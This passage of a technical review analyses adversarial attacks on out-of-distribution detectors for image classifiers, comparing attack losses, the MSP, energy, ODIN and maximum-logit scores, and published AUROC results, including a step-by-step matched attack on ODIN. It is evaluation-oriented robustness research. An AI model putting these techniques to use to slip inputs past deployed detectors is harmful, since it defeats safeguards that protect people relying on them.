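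| 0 | (2, 1, −4) | 0.730 | 0.594 | 2.65 |
| 1 | (3, 1, −1) | 0.867 | 0.441 | 2.14 |

Suppose the input starts at u = 0. If it is OOD and the threshold is 0.8, the detector flags it. An attack that increases log-MSP or decreases entropy moves it to u = 1, where it gets past the detector. An attack that increases the cross-entropy to uniform moves it to u = −1, where the MSP is 0.500 and the detector still flags it. If the input is instead ID and the threshold is 0.7, decreasing log-MSP moves it to u = −1 and the detector rejects it. Decreasing the cross-entropy to uniform moves it to u = 1, where the MSP is higher than at the start and the detector still accepts it. In both cases, the mismatched attack makes the detector look better than it does without an attack, even though the optimiser succeeds in optimising the loss it was given.

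The example exaggerates the conflict by having one number control everything. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and the attacker can often use some to raise the leading class and others to lower an unlikely one. How often the conflict prevents an attack on a real network has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the algebra.

### What published attacks use

Published attacks use different losses, even when they target the same score. Chen and colleagues introduced their attack together with a training method called ALOE. The same researchers used another loss in *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020).

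| Attack | Loss for ID→OOD | Loss for OOD→ID |
|---|---|---|
| ALOE | cross-entropy to uniform | entropy |
| ATOM | no attack on ID images | cross-entropy to uniform |
| HALO | cross-entropy to uniform | cross-entropy to uniform |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | no attack on ID images | MSP |

The ALOE attack uses entropy for OOD images, where increasing the cross-entropy to uniform can leave two classes tied. For ID images, it uses the cross-entropy to uniform, whose large gradient on saturated outputs is useful. The algebra supports this combination, though log-MSP would match the detection score more closely than entropy in OOD→ID attacks. In training, however, ALOE perturbs the auxiliary outliers by maximising the cross-entropy to uniform, so the defence trains against a different OOD→ID loss from the one used to test it.

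The wording around these losses can be misleading. Next to its formulas for the cross-entropy to uniform, HALO's pseudocode describes the goal as changing the entropy. A proof elsewhere in the same paper uses a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the output p to the uniform distribution U. Lyons Keenan and colleagues show that

KL(p‖U) = log K − H

This is minus the entropy plus a constant, so increasing it is the same as decreasing entropy. The KL divergence in the other direction satisfies

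KL(U‖p) = (cross-entropy to uniform) − log K

The ALOE paper also describes its perturbed outliers as maximising a KL divergence, but its equation contains the cross-entropy to uniform, which matches the description only if the divergence is KL(U‖p). KL(U‖p) and KL(p‖U) are both zero for a uniform output, so the choice between them seems harmless when the aim is to flatten the output. But KL(p‖U) can't exceed log K, whereas KL(U‖p) has no upper limit, so a description of an OOD→ID attack needs to specify which divergence it increases.

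HALO's main experiments add a further mismatch, because they pair most classifiers with the GEN score while the attack's loss is neither GEN nor entropy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe GEN as similar to entropy but more sensitive to small deviations. An attack on GEN itself might find images that this one misses, so the reported AUROCs could be somewhat too high.

In the ATOM paper, Chen and colleagues used one OOD→ID loss, the cross-entropy to uniform, against several softmax-based detectors, including MSP and ODIN. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, both detectors accepted almost every attacked OOD image at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The mismatch between this loss and MSP therefore did not protect an undefended classifier. The AUROCs still differed, at 13.82% for MSP and 0.18% for ODIN, although both detectors used ordinary, undefended training.

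Rounding may explain the difference. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax, so its scores stay well below 1, whereas MSP can round to exactly 1. The standard AUROC counts a tie between an ID and an OOD image as half a win for the detector. If all attacked OOD images and 27.64% of ID images had an MSP of exactly 1, these ties alone would give an AUROC of 13.82%. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the loss ranks outputs differently from MSP, which could leave some OOD images just below the most confident ID images. Recomputing the AUROC with log-odds, which don't saturate, would distinguish between the two explanations.

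Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the same problem with ties and define a conservative AUC that gives no credit for them. A classifier that gives every image the same confidence gets 50% under the usual definition and 0% under the conservative one. Using the conservative AUC did not change their reported numbers, but they had seen models whose confidences became indistinguishable at the available precision.

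Their attack maximises MSP directly, without a surrogate. It uses Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps and five random restarts. Maximising MSP is the matching objective for an OOD→ID attack. Rounding matters less there than in an ID→OOD attack, because an OOD image whose output has saturated has already passed the detector.

The size of the gradient matters more in training, where weight updates normally depend on it and not only on its sign. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare outlier exposure, which uses the cross-entropy to uniform on outliers, with CEDA, which penalises log-MSP on them. They say the difference is usually minor in practice. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROCs without an attack were close, at 92.4% for outlier exposure and 91.8% for CEDA. Under their OOD→ID attack with a budget of 0.01, the AUROCs fell to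 11.0% for outlier exposure and 31.9% for CEDA.

CEDA does better in that comparison, but part of its apparent robustness may come from the weakness of the attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that CEDA looked much more robust before they added perturbed images transferred from other models. They also found that replacing log-MSP with the cross-entropy to uniform improved ACET, a related method that trains on attacked outliers. The reason may be that attacked outliers often have saturated outputs, where log-MSP gives almost no training signal and the cross-entropy to uniform gives a strong one. This explanation is also derived from the gradients, and they did not test it.

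None of these papers compares the three losses against the same detector with the same budget and number of steps. Their results can't be combined to make that comparison, because ALOE's tests use a budget of 1/255 and attack both in-distribution and OOD images, while ATOM's use 8/255 and attack only OOD images. An evaluator can avoid depending on one loss by running several and keeping, for each image, the version with the most damaging detection score. The same rule applies to the steps within a single run. In their ACET training, Bitterwolf and colleagues keep the image with the highest confidence from any step, whereas the ALOE and HALO pseudocode returns the last one. When a surrogate loss and MSP rank images differently, the last image can have a lower MSP than an earlier one.

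## What the attack does to detectors in experiments

Chen and colleagues showed in 2020 that changing each colour channel of each pixel by at most one brightness level is enough to reverse an MSP detector's ranking on small photographs. They trained a separate DenseNet, a strong convolutional network at the time, on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They tested each classifier on six OOD sets, of which four contained scenes, one textures and one house numbers. For the traffic-sign classifier, CIFAR-10 images replaced the house numbers. The attack perturbed both the ID and the OOD images, using ten steps within a budget of 1/255.

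The table gives percentages averaged over the six sets. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly changes the image before computing the softmax. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal features are from those of the training classes. The outlier exposure rows also use MSP as the score.

| Training data | Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attack |
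|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 91.61 | 10.34 | 51.67 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 93.92 | 28.45 | 25.76 | 93.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 88.53 | 32.54 | 31.01 | 89.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 | 4.47 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 71.89 | 2.39 | 81.72 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 83.63 | 21.02 | 58.84 | 98.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 70.85 | 17.92 | 53.75 | 95.79 |
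| CIFAR-100 | outlier exposure | 87.73 | 2.94 | 56.49 | 100.00 |
| traffic signs | MSP | 98.45 | 73.27 | 1.13 | 97.59 |
| traffic signs | ODIN | 98.81 | 75.41 | 1.42 | 75.94 |
| traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 98.29 | 70.45 | 1.31 | 100.00 |
| traffic signs | outlier exposure | 99.92 | 96.09 | 0.02 | 25.85 |

An AUROC of 10.34% means that the attacked OOD image outscores the attacked ID image in about nine pairs out of ten. If the attack had only made the scores uninformative, the AUROC would be close to 50%. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports the same pattern. When both classes were attacked, the AUROC fell to zero for five of seven detectors, which indicates a complete reversal of the ranking.

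Swapping the detector's answers would raise the result on attacked images from 10.34% to 89.66% but lower it on unmodified images from 91.61% to 8.39%. The attacker could then defeat the swapped detector by leaving the images unmodified.

Changing the threshold doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues also report the lowest error at any threshold, where the error is the average of the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted. For MSP on CIFAR-10, the attack raises this error from 14.06% to 50.00%, the same as for a detector that accepts every image.

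MSP's AUROC stays much higher on traffic signs, at 73.27%, but 97.59% of the OOD images still pass at the threshold that accepts 95% of the signs. Larger budgets lower the AUROC to 26.11% at 2/255 and 6.39% at 4/255. The traffic-sign classifier seems to react less to small changes in general. An ordinary attack on its predicted labels with a budget of 1/255 left its accuracy at 88.47%, compared with 25.38% for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

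Outlier exposure was the best detector on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, but the attack raised its FPR95 from 4.47% to 99.99%. On traffic signs its AUROC fell more slowly and was still 66.91% at a perturbation size of 4/255, although its FPR95 at that size was 99.97%.

The table does not reliably show which detector is the most robust. The attack on ODIN uses the ordinary softmax output and leaves out the rescaling and the nudge, so ODIN's higher AUROC may just reflect a less suitable attack. The Mahalanobis detector had its own attack, which also left out a preprocessing step. With a budget of 4/255, all four detectors have an AUROC below 1.5% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, with fixed random seeds, so gaps of a few points between detectors could be chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the falls of 56 to 81 points on CIFAR-10.

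### Large pretrained models

These networks are now old, and the CIFAR ones learned from only 50,000 images. A larger model with broader training might resist the attack better. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Its developers had pretrained it on a much larger image collection before it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, which looks similar to CIFAR-100, so the task is hard. Humans reach an AUROC of about 96% on this task.

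Fort attacked only OOD images, 128 in total, and each attack followed the gradient of the score used by the detector it targeted. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. The last detector uses CLIP to compare an image with the names of the ID and OOD classes, so it needs the OOD names in advance.

| Detection score | AUROC, no attack (%) | AUROC at 1/255 (%) |
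|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| relative Mahalanobis | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68 | below 10 |

Pretraining gave MSP a much higher AUROC on unmodified images than the DenseNet had for CIFAR-100, though the OOD data were different. Pretraining didn't prevent the reversal, even when the attack changed only the OOD images. The reversal also occurred on an easier task, with house numbers as the OOD data, where the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 99.40% to 34.47%.

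The attack was probably not the strongest possible at this budget. Fort took 30 steps of 0.0003 without projecting back onto a budget, then recorded each image's score at the point where its largest pixel change reached 1/255. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches 1/255 after about 13 steps. PGD could have used the remaining steps to search within the budget.

The attacker had an advantage in another respect, the number of pixels it could change. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 by 32 and attacked the enlarged versions, which have 144 times as many pixels. When Fort instead perturbed the small image before enlarging it, the AUROC at 1/255 was 93.11% for Mahalanobis and 90.13% for the relative version, which was no longer ahead. There is no such figure for MSP, so its 27.48% is hard to compare with the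 DenseNet results, which come from attacks on small images. Attacking the larger image is the realistic choice, though, for photographs that already have 384 by 384 pixels or more.

Averaging the scores of two networks reduced the damage. With input images of 224 by 224 pixels, the Mahalanobis AUROC under attack was 68.67% for the pair, against 56.14% and 54.94% for the networks separately. The pair did best with the relative score, for which the attack lowered AUROC from 97.69% to 78.64%. The paper's table lists this 19.05-point drop as 9.05.

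### Choosing the class as well

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) had already shown how an attacker can also choose the class that an OOD image passes as. The attack minimises −log p(T | x), the ordinary classification loss with the target class T as the label. MSP is the highest class probability, so an image passes the detector once p(T | x) reaches the threshold. If p(T | x) is above 1/2, T is also the predicted class.

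Targeting a chosen class is harder than an OOD→ID attack that accepts any class, but undefended classifiers were still easy to attack. Sehwag and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier assign ImageNet photographs to randomly chosen classes with a success rate of 100% and a mean confidence of 1.00. Adversarial training on ID images gave incomplete protection. With a budget of 8/255, attacks on a classifier trained this way reached the target class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 87.9% of noise images.

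They then tested whether the attacked images would pass two detectors, ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier that learns to give uniform outputs on synthetic outliers. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of ID images, and the table shows the percentage of attacked OOD images that passed.

| OOD images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 8/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 |
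|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| handwritten digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

ODIN's success against attacked noise images depended on the network. The table reports results for a DenseNet, but on a wide residual network nearly all of these images passed undetected.

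The calibrated classifier looks more robust, since no more than about half of the attacked images passed even when the budget doubled. Sehwag and colleagues found that the rate stayed well below 100% even with no limit on the perturbation, and they suspected that uninformative gradients were the cause. They are almost certainly right, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the detector accepts 95% of those. The optimiser must have missed perturbations that would have worked, so the figures near 47% are weak evidence of the detector's robustness.

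Some of their attacks worked without access to the model's parameters or in the physical world. Using only the confidence scores returned by a commercial content-moderation service, they made 30 harmless images register as any of four objectionable categories. This took about 3,000 queries on average and gave a mean confidence of 0.7. They also printed custom signs that a traffic-sign classifier read as the intended road sign in 95.2% of cases, with no limit on how much the design could change. Neither experiment included an OOD detector, but both produced the high confidence in a chosen class that defeats MSP.

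### Fooling the classifier is a different task

An ordinary attack on a classifier uses PGD to increase the classification loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class. The attack can keep increasing the loss after the predicted label changes, because the loss grows as p(y | x) approaches zero.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. As an attack lowers this probability to 0.5, MSP also falls to 0.5. If the attack lowers it further, to 0.01, the wrong class's probability rises to 0.99, and MSP returns to 0.99. An ID→OOD attack aims for the minimum MSP, 0.5, whereas a classifier attack with enough budget continues past that point until the classifier is confident in the wrong class.

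This probably explains why MSP flagged so few of the classifier-attacked images in the test by Chen and colleagues. Three other detectors also flagged few. The table gives the percentage flagged as OOD at thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary ID images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.75 | 0.06 |
| ODIN | 4.02 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.13 | 4.29 |
| outlier exposure | 12.22 | 4.36 |

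The attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.08% to 25.38% and that of the CIFAR-100 network from 75.26% to 7.29%. Both networks therefore misclassified most of the images, and MSP accepted nearly all of them as in-distribution.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found the same effect at larger budgets. They attacked 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD on the classification loss, then measured how well several scores separated clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC is the probability that a clean image scores higher than an attacked one. Both groups are ID, so these AUROCs don't measure OOD detection. The last column gives the ordinary OOD result for comparison.

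| Score | AUROC at 2/255 (%) | AUROC at 4/255 (%) | AUROC at 8/255 (%) | House numbers as OOD, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 89.0 |
| energy | 36.6 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 88.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| consistency | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.1 |
| feature drift | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 76.8 |

At 8/255, an attacked image has a higher MSP than a clean one in almost 98% of pairs, because the attack gives the wrong class a very high probability, even though its loss doesn't include MSP. The energy score, another function of the logits, fails in the same way. The consistency score records whether the label and confidence remain stable under six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, and feature drift measures how far the internal features move under those changes. Both remain useful here, but this attack wasn't designed to defeat them.

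Softmax confidence looked more promising for catching such images in 2016. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) observed that attacks which stop when the new class reaches about 50% are easy to detect, since clean images usually score higher. They knew an attacker could continue past that point, but thought this would require a more visible change. When they forced the attacked images' softmax output to be within one standard deviation of the clean mean, the largest pixel change grew from 0.081 to 0.103 and 17% of attempts failed.

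That constraint was stricter than necessary, because it also ruled out unusually confident outputs, which an MSP detector accepts. Kalita and Singh's PGD attacks did not have it. Their largest budget, 8/255 (about 0.031), was well below both of the 2016 figures, but it reversed the MSP ranking almost completely. The comparison is only rough because the networks and attack methods differ.

The goals of the various attacks can be set side by side:

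| Attack | Starting image | Label required | MSP required |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the classifier | ID | any wrong class | none |
| ID→OOD | ID | none | below the threshold |
| OOD→ID | OOD | none | at or above the threshold |
| OOD→ID with a chosen class | OOD | the chosen class | at or above the threshold |
| on classifier and detector together | ID | any wrong class | at or above the threshold |

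A classifier attack is therefore a bad substitute for an ID→OOD attack. It can raise confidence when the ID→OOD attack needs to lower it, so an evaluator who used it might conclude that MSP is robust to perturbations of ID images. The usual version isn't defined on OOD images, because they have no correct label to move away from.

Attacking the classifier and detector together takes little extra effort against MSP, since the confidence often recovers by itself. With other scores, an attack that evades the detector may change the prediction less often. Kalita and Singh tested this with a consistency score by adding a penalty for unstable predictions to the attack's loss, using four networks and a budget of 4/255. Without the penalty, 98% of attacks changed the prediction, and the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 81%. They tried only two nonzero penalty weights. With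 the smaller one, 70% of attacks changed the prediction and the AUROC was 67%. With the larger one, these fell to 6% and 9%.

The compromise was much less severe in *TriScore* (2026), which tests a detector that combines energy with boundary probes and a consistency check. With the attack tuned for each network, 40 steps at 4/255 changed the label of at least 99.7% of correctly classified images. The share that got past the detector ranged from 85% on ViT-B/16, a smaller relative of the transformer in Fort's tests, to 99% on Swin-T, another vision transformer.

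## Temperature, maximum-logit and energy scores

A defender can compute a different detection score S from the same classifier, and the attack then has to change. An OOD→ID attack follows the gradient of S with respect to the pixels, and an ID→OOD attack follows the negative of that gradient. For a matched attack, the loss L in the PGD loop has to be S itself or a quantity that always rises and falls with S.

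### Scores from the same logits

The maximum logit is maxᵢ zᵢ, the largest class score before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed it as a baseline for classifiers with many classes, because unnormalised logits don't depend on the number of classes. It is still a strong baseline. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) reduced its FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 6.73% by combining it with several other large logits, chosen separately for each model. An attack on this detector would have to change those logits as well.

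Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. Energy is lower for ID inputs, so the detection score is −E(x). At T = 1 this is the log-sum-exp of the logits, or LSE. An attacker who works with E directly has to lower it in an OOD→ID attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing MSP with LSE reduced the FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six OOD sets. The AUROC changed much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and fell on two of the six sets.

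Generalised entropy (GEN) uses the softmax probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the score as

GEN(x) = −Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

where the sum covers the M most probable classes and γ lies between 0 and 1. A small γ makes the score sensitive to very unlikely classes. With γ = 0.1, a class with probability 0.0001 adds 0.398 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.786. In ordinary entropy the same two classes add 0.0009 and 0.230. An OOD→ID attack on GEN can therefore gain a lot by making unlikely classes even less likely. The cross-entropy to uniform has the same sensitivity, so the loss that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used against GEN is probably a better substitute than entropy would have been.

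ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax and takes the largest resulting probability:

S_T(x) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

It evaluates this score on a slightly altered image, a step that also affects the attack.

### Why MSP and energy can disagree

With m again as the top class, log-MSP can be written as

log-MSP = zₘ − LSE

Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue against MSP. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number have almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but their LSE values are 11.19 and 7.11.

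Adding a constant to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged and adds the same constant to the maximum logit and to LSE. An attacker who could change (2, 1, 0) to (5, 4, 3) would raise LSE from 2.41 to 5.41 without changing any class probability. The classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the common level of an image's logits, which must also depend on factors such as the network's architecture and how it was optimised. This weakens the claim by Liu and colleagues that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID data.

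The scores can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a perturbation changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, −2, −3):

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.665 | 0.936 |
| GEN, with γ = 0.5 and all three classes | −1.188 | −0.585 |
| top logit minus mean logit | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| maximum logit | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| LSE | 2.41 | 1.07 |

At high temperature, ODIN ranks inputs by the quantity in the third row, as shown below. The top logit fell, but the others fell further, so the softmax output became more peaked. If the input is OOD and the MSP threshold is 0.8, the perturbation makes the MSP detector accept it. An energy detector with a threshold of 2 accepts the original input but flags the perturbed one.

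This disagreement is limited because log-MSP can't exceed zero. From an MSP of 0.665, it can rise by at most 0.408. By the identity, LSE changes by the change in the top logit minus the change in log-MSP, so an attack on MSP that raises the top logit by more than 0.408 from this starting point must also raise LSE. Even from a uniform output over ten classes, a rise of more than 2.30 in the top logit is enough. Attacks on real networks may often exceed these amounts. In Kalita and Singh's tests, attacks on the classifier damaged MSP and energy almost equally, as one would expect if the wrong class's logit rose substantially.

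A more common problem may be that the attack on MSP stops too early. The house-number image already has an MSP of 0.99, so its log-MSP can rise by only about 0.01, but its LSE would have to rise by 4.08 to match that of the CIFAR-10 photograph. An attack on LSE can keep raising the logits after MSP has nearly reached its maximum.

ID→OOD attacks on MSP can also fail against the energy score. Changing the logits from (8, 0, 0) to (8, 8, 0) lowers the MSP from 0.999 to 0.500 but raises LSE from 8.00 to 8.69, so the energy detector scores the image as more in-distribution than before. To lower LSE substantially, an attack has to reduce every large logit, including any that rise after the top one falls.

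### Comparing the gradients

The gradients with respect to the logits show which classes' logits each attack pushes up or down. The last column gives the gradients at logits (2, 1, 0).

| Score | Gradient with respect to zⱼ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| log-MSP | (1 if j = m, else 0) − pⱼ | (0.335, −0.245, −0.090) |
| maximum logit | 1 if j = m, else 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| LSE | pⱼ | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) |
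| top logit minus mean | (1 if j = m, else 0) − 1/K | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) |

An OOD→ID attack on MSP pushes the runner-up down, while one on LSE pushes it up. Both raise the top class. The inner product of the two gradients shows whether a small step along one also increases the other:

pₘ − Σⱼ pⱼ² = Σⱼ pⱼ(pₘ − pⱼ)

Every term on the right is at least zero because pₘ is the largest probability. So if the attacker could change the logits directly, a small step along the log-MSP gradient would never lower LSE to first order.

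The inner product is zero at a uniform output and at a one-hot output, where one class has all the probability. At a uniform output, the two gradients are perpendicular, so a small step along the log-MSP gradient doesn't change LSE to first order. Near a one-hot output, the inner product shrinks because the log-MSP gradient shrinks. The angle between the gradients doesn't approach 90 degrees, and for three classes it approaches about 35 degrees if the other two stay equally likely. The two attacks can therefore still agree well near a one-hot output, apart from rounding error.

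In practice the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects several logits. The Jacobian J is the matrix of these effects, with one row for each logit and one column for each pixel value. If a score has gradient g with respect to the logits, its gradient with respect to the pixels is Jᵀg. For two scores with logit gradients g and h, the inner product of their pixel gradients is therefore gᵀJJᵀh, which can be negative even when gᵀh is positive.

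For example, suppose the attacker controls a single number u, and raising u moves the logits from (2, 1, 0) toward (1, −2, −3), at rates −1, −3 and −3. At the start, log-MSP rises at a rate of 0.67 while LSE falls at a rate of 1.67, so the attacker must raise u to increase MSP but lower it to increase LSE. The two scores' gradients with respect to the logits still have a positive inner product, but the attacker can't move the logits exactly along either gradient.

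Using only the sign of the gradient can create a conflict even when the pixel gradients agree overall. For example, suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0), increasing pixel a raises them at rates 1, 1.2 and 1.2, and increasing pixel b raises only the first, at rate 1.

| Score | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|
| log-MSP | −0.067 | 0.335 |
| LSE | 1.067 | 0.665 |

The inner product is 0.151, so a small step in proportion to the log-MSP gradient would raise both scores. But the sign step moves both pixels by the same amount, lowering a and raising b. With a step of 0.1, the logits become (2, 0.88, −0.12). MSP rises from 0.665 to 0.691, but LSE falls from 2.41 to 2.37. The change in pixel a has little effect on MSP but is the main reason LSE falls.

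One practical advantage of LSE as an attack loss is that its gradient with respect to the logits never vanishes, because the gradient's entries are the softmax probabilities, which sum to 1. This matters for classifiers that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with auxiliary outliers. Their training penalises ID images whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another. The fine-tuned classifier had an average FPR95 of 3.32% on CIFAR-10, against 8.53% for outlier exposure. An attack that reused the training penalty as its loss would not start on an OOD image whose energy is already above the outlier margin, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there, whereas LSE would still give the attack a direction.

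### Attacking ODIN

At high temperature, ODIN's ranking takes a simple form. The score is

S_T(x) = 1 / Σᵢ exp((zᵢ − zₘ)/T)

When T is large, each exponential is close to 1 + (zᵢ − zₘ)/T. With z̄ as the mean logit, this gives

1/S_T(x) ≈ K − (K/T)(zₘ − z̄)

A larger gap between the top logit and the mean therefore gives a higher score. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* proves this limit for ODIN without its image alteration. In its experiments, raising the temperature above about 100 made little further difference, and T = 1,000 was the usual choice.

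The temperature changes how much a second logit close to the largest lowers the score. In one of the paper's examples, a dog photograph gives "dog" the largest logit and "cat" a similar one, while the logits of less similar classes are much lower. At T = 1, the high "cat" logit reduces the MSP. At high temperature, the score depends on the gap between the largest logit and the mean of all the logits. "Cat" is only one of the classes in that mean, and the much lower logits of the others keep the score high. For example, the logits (4, 4, −10) give a lower MSP than (4, 0, 0), but a larger gap between the top logit and the mean, 4.67 against 2.67. An attacker can therefore raise ODIN's score by lowering the logits of unlikely classes, without separating the two largest logits.

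*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes temperature scaling as moving the softmax score back into logit space and says this led to the maximum-logit score. The temperature-scaled and maximum-logit scores are still different targets for an attack. Adding a constant to every logit raises the maximum logit but doesn't change ODIN's temperature-scaled score, because the mean logit rises by the same amount.

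High-temperature ODIN is also closely related to a loss that attackers already use. The cross-entropy to uniform is LSE − z̄, so

zₘ − z̄ = log-MSP + (cross-entropy to uniform)

When the output is nearly one-hot, log-MSP is close to zero, so the maximum logit and the negative energy are almost equal. This may help explain why ATOM's attack, which used that loss, left ODIN with a lower AUROC than MSP.

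The second half of ODIN is its input preprocessing. Before computing the final score, the detector replaces x with

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log S_T(x))

where η sets the size of the change. Chen and colleagues set η to 0.0014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0028 for CIFAR-100, or about 0.36/255 and 0.71/255. These changes are not negligible beside their attack budget of 1/255.

The detector's actual score is S_T(x̃), so the attacker has to differentiate that. A small change in x usually leaves the signs in the preprocessing formula as they are, and x̃ then moves by the same amount as x. The required gradient is therefore that of log S_T evaluated at x̃, which the attacker uses to change x. Each step of a matched attack works as follows:

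1. Compute the gradient of log S_T at the current image x.
2. Use its sign to form x̃, as the detector does.
3. Compute the gradient of log S_T at x̃, with the signs from the first gradient held fixed.
4. Apply the PGD step and the two clips to x, not to x̃.

Including preprocessing in the attack requires two gradient computations per step instead of one, but it accounts for an effect that the attack would otherwise miss. To first order, preprocessing adds η times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients to log S_T, and ODIN relies on this addition being larger for ID images. An OOD→ID attacker therefore benefits from moving an image to where the score is both high and steep, while an ID→OOD attacker benefits from moving it to where the score is low and flat. The gradient at x̃ includes this change in steepness, at least approximately.

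The attack isn't exact where a pixel's gradient changes sign, because x̃ jumps by 2η in that pixel and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. This is another reason to keep the most damaging image from the run instead of the last one.

Chen and colleagues' attack omitted ODIN's temperature scaling and input preprocessing, so ODIN's AUROC of 28.45% on the attacked CIFAR-10 images is only an upper limit on its AUROC under an attack that includes both.

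### Attacks on the maximum logit in practice

In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) attacked a maximum-logit detector using several different losses. Open-set recognition is OOD detection where the OOD images show classes missing from the training data. They used a small convolutional network that distinguishes 20 classes of TinyImageNet, with the other 180 classes as OOD data. Without an attack, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 83%.

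They were following up a prediction by Dietterich and Guyer that an attacker could very easily raise at least one logit, and might also be able to lower enough of them to cause false alarms. Lowering the score looks harder because another class can take over when the top logit falls. They therefore tried losses that involve more than the top class:

| Loss | Formula | Attack types |
|---|---|---|
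| maximum logit | maxᵢ zᵢ | both |
| 2-norm | √(Σᵢ zᵢ²) | both |
| log-MSP | log maxᵢ pᵢ | OOD→ID |
| sum-exp | Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) | ID→OOD |

The OOD→ID attacks increase these losses and the ID→OOD attacks decrease them. The 2-norm gives the most weight to logits that are far from zero, whether positive or negative. Increasing it can therefore push a large negative logit further down instead of raising the top one, although this rarely happened in the experiments. The 2-norm cannot decrease further once all logits reach zero, whereas sum-exp keeps falling as the logits become negative. Sum-exp is the exponential of LSE, so in exact arithmetic a sign-based attack on it takes the same steps as an attack on the energy score.

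Enevoldsen and colleagues compared a single large step with an iterative attack that adapts the step size for each pixel value. The next table gives the AUROC when the attacker knows which images are ID and which are OOD and perturbs only one group.

| Attack | Loss | One step (%) | Iterative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID→OOD | 2-norm | 34 | 6 |
| OOD→ID | maximum logit | 12 | 1 |

Perturbing both groups almost completely reversed the ranking. The one-step ID→OOD attack used a budget of 0.04 and the other attacks used 0.07, so the fall from 34% to 6% can't be attributed to iterating alone. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.07 is about 18/255, far larger than the 1/255 in the tests by Chen and colleagues. These results therefore don't show how well the detector would handle barely visible changes.

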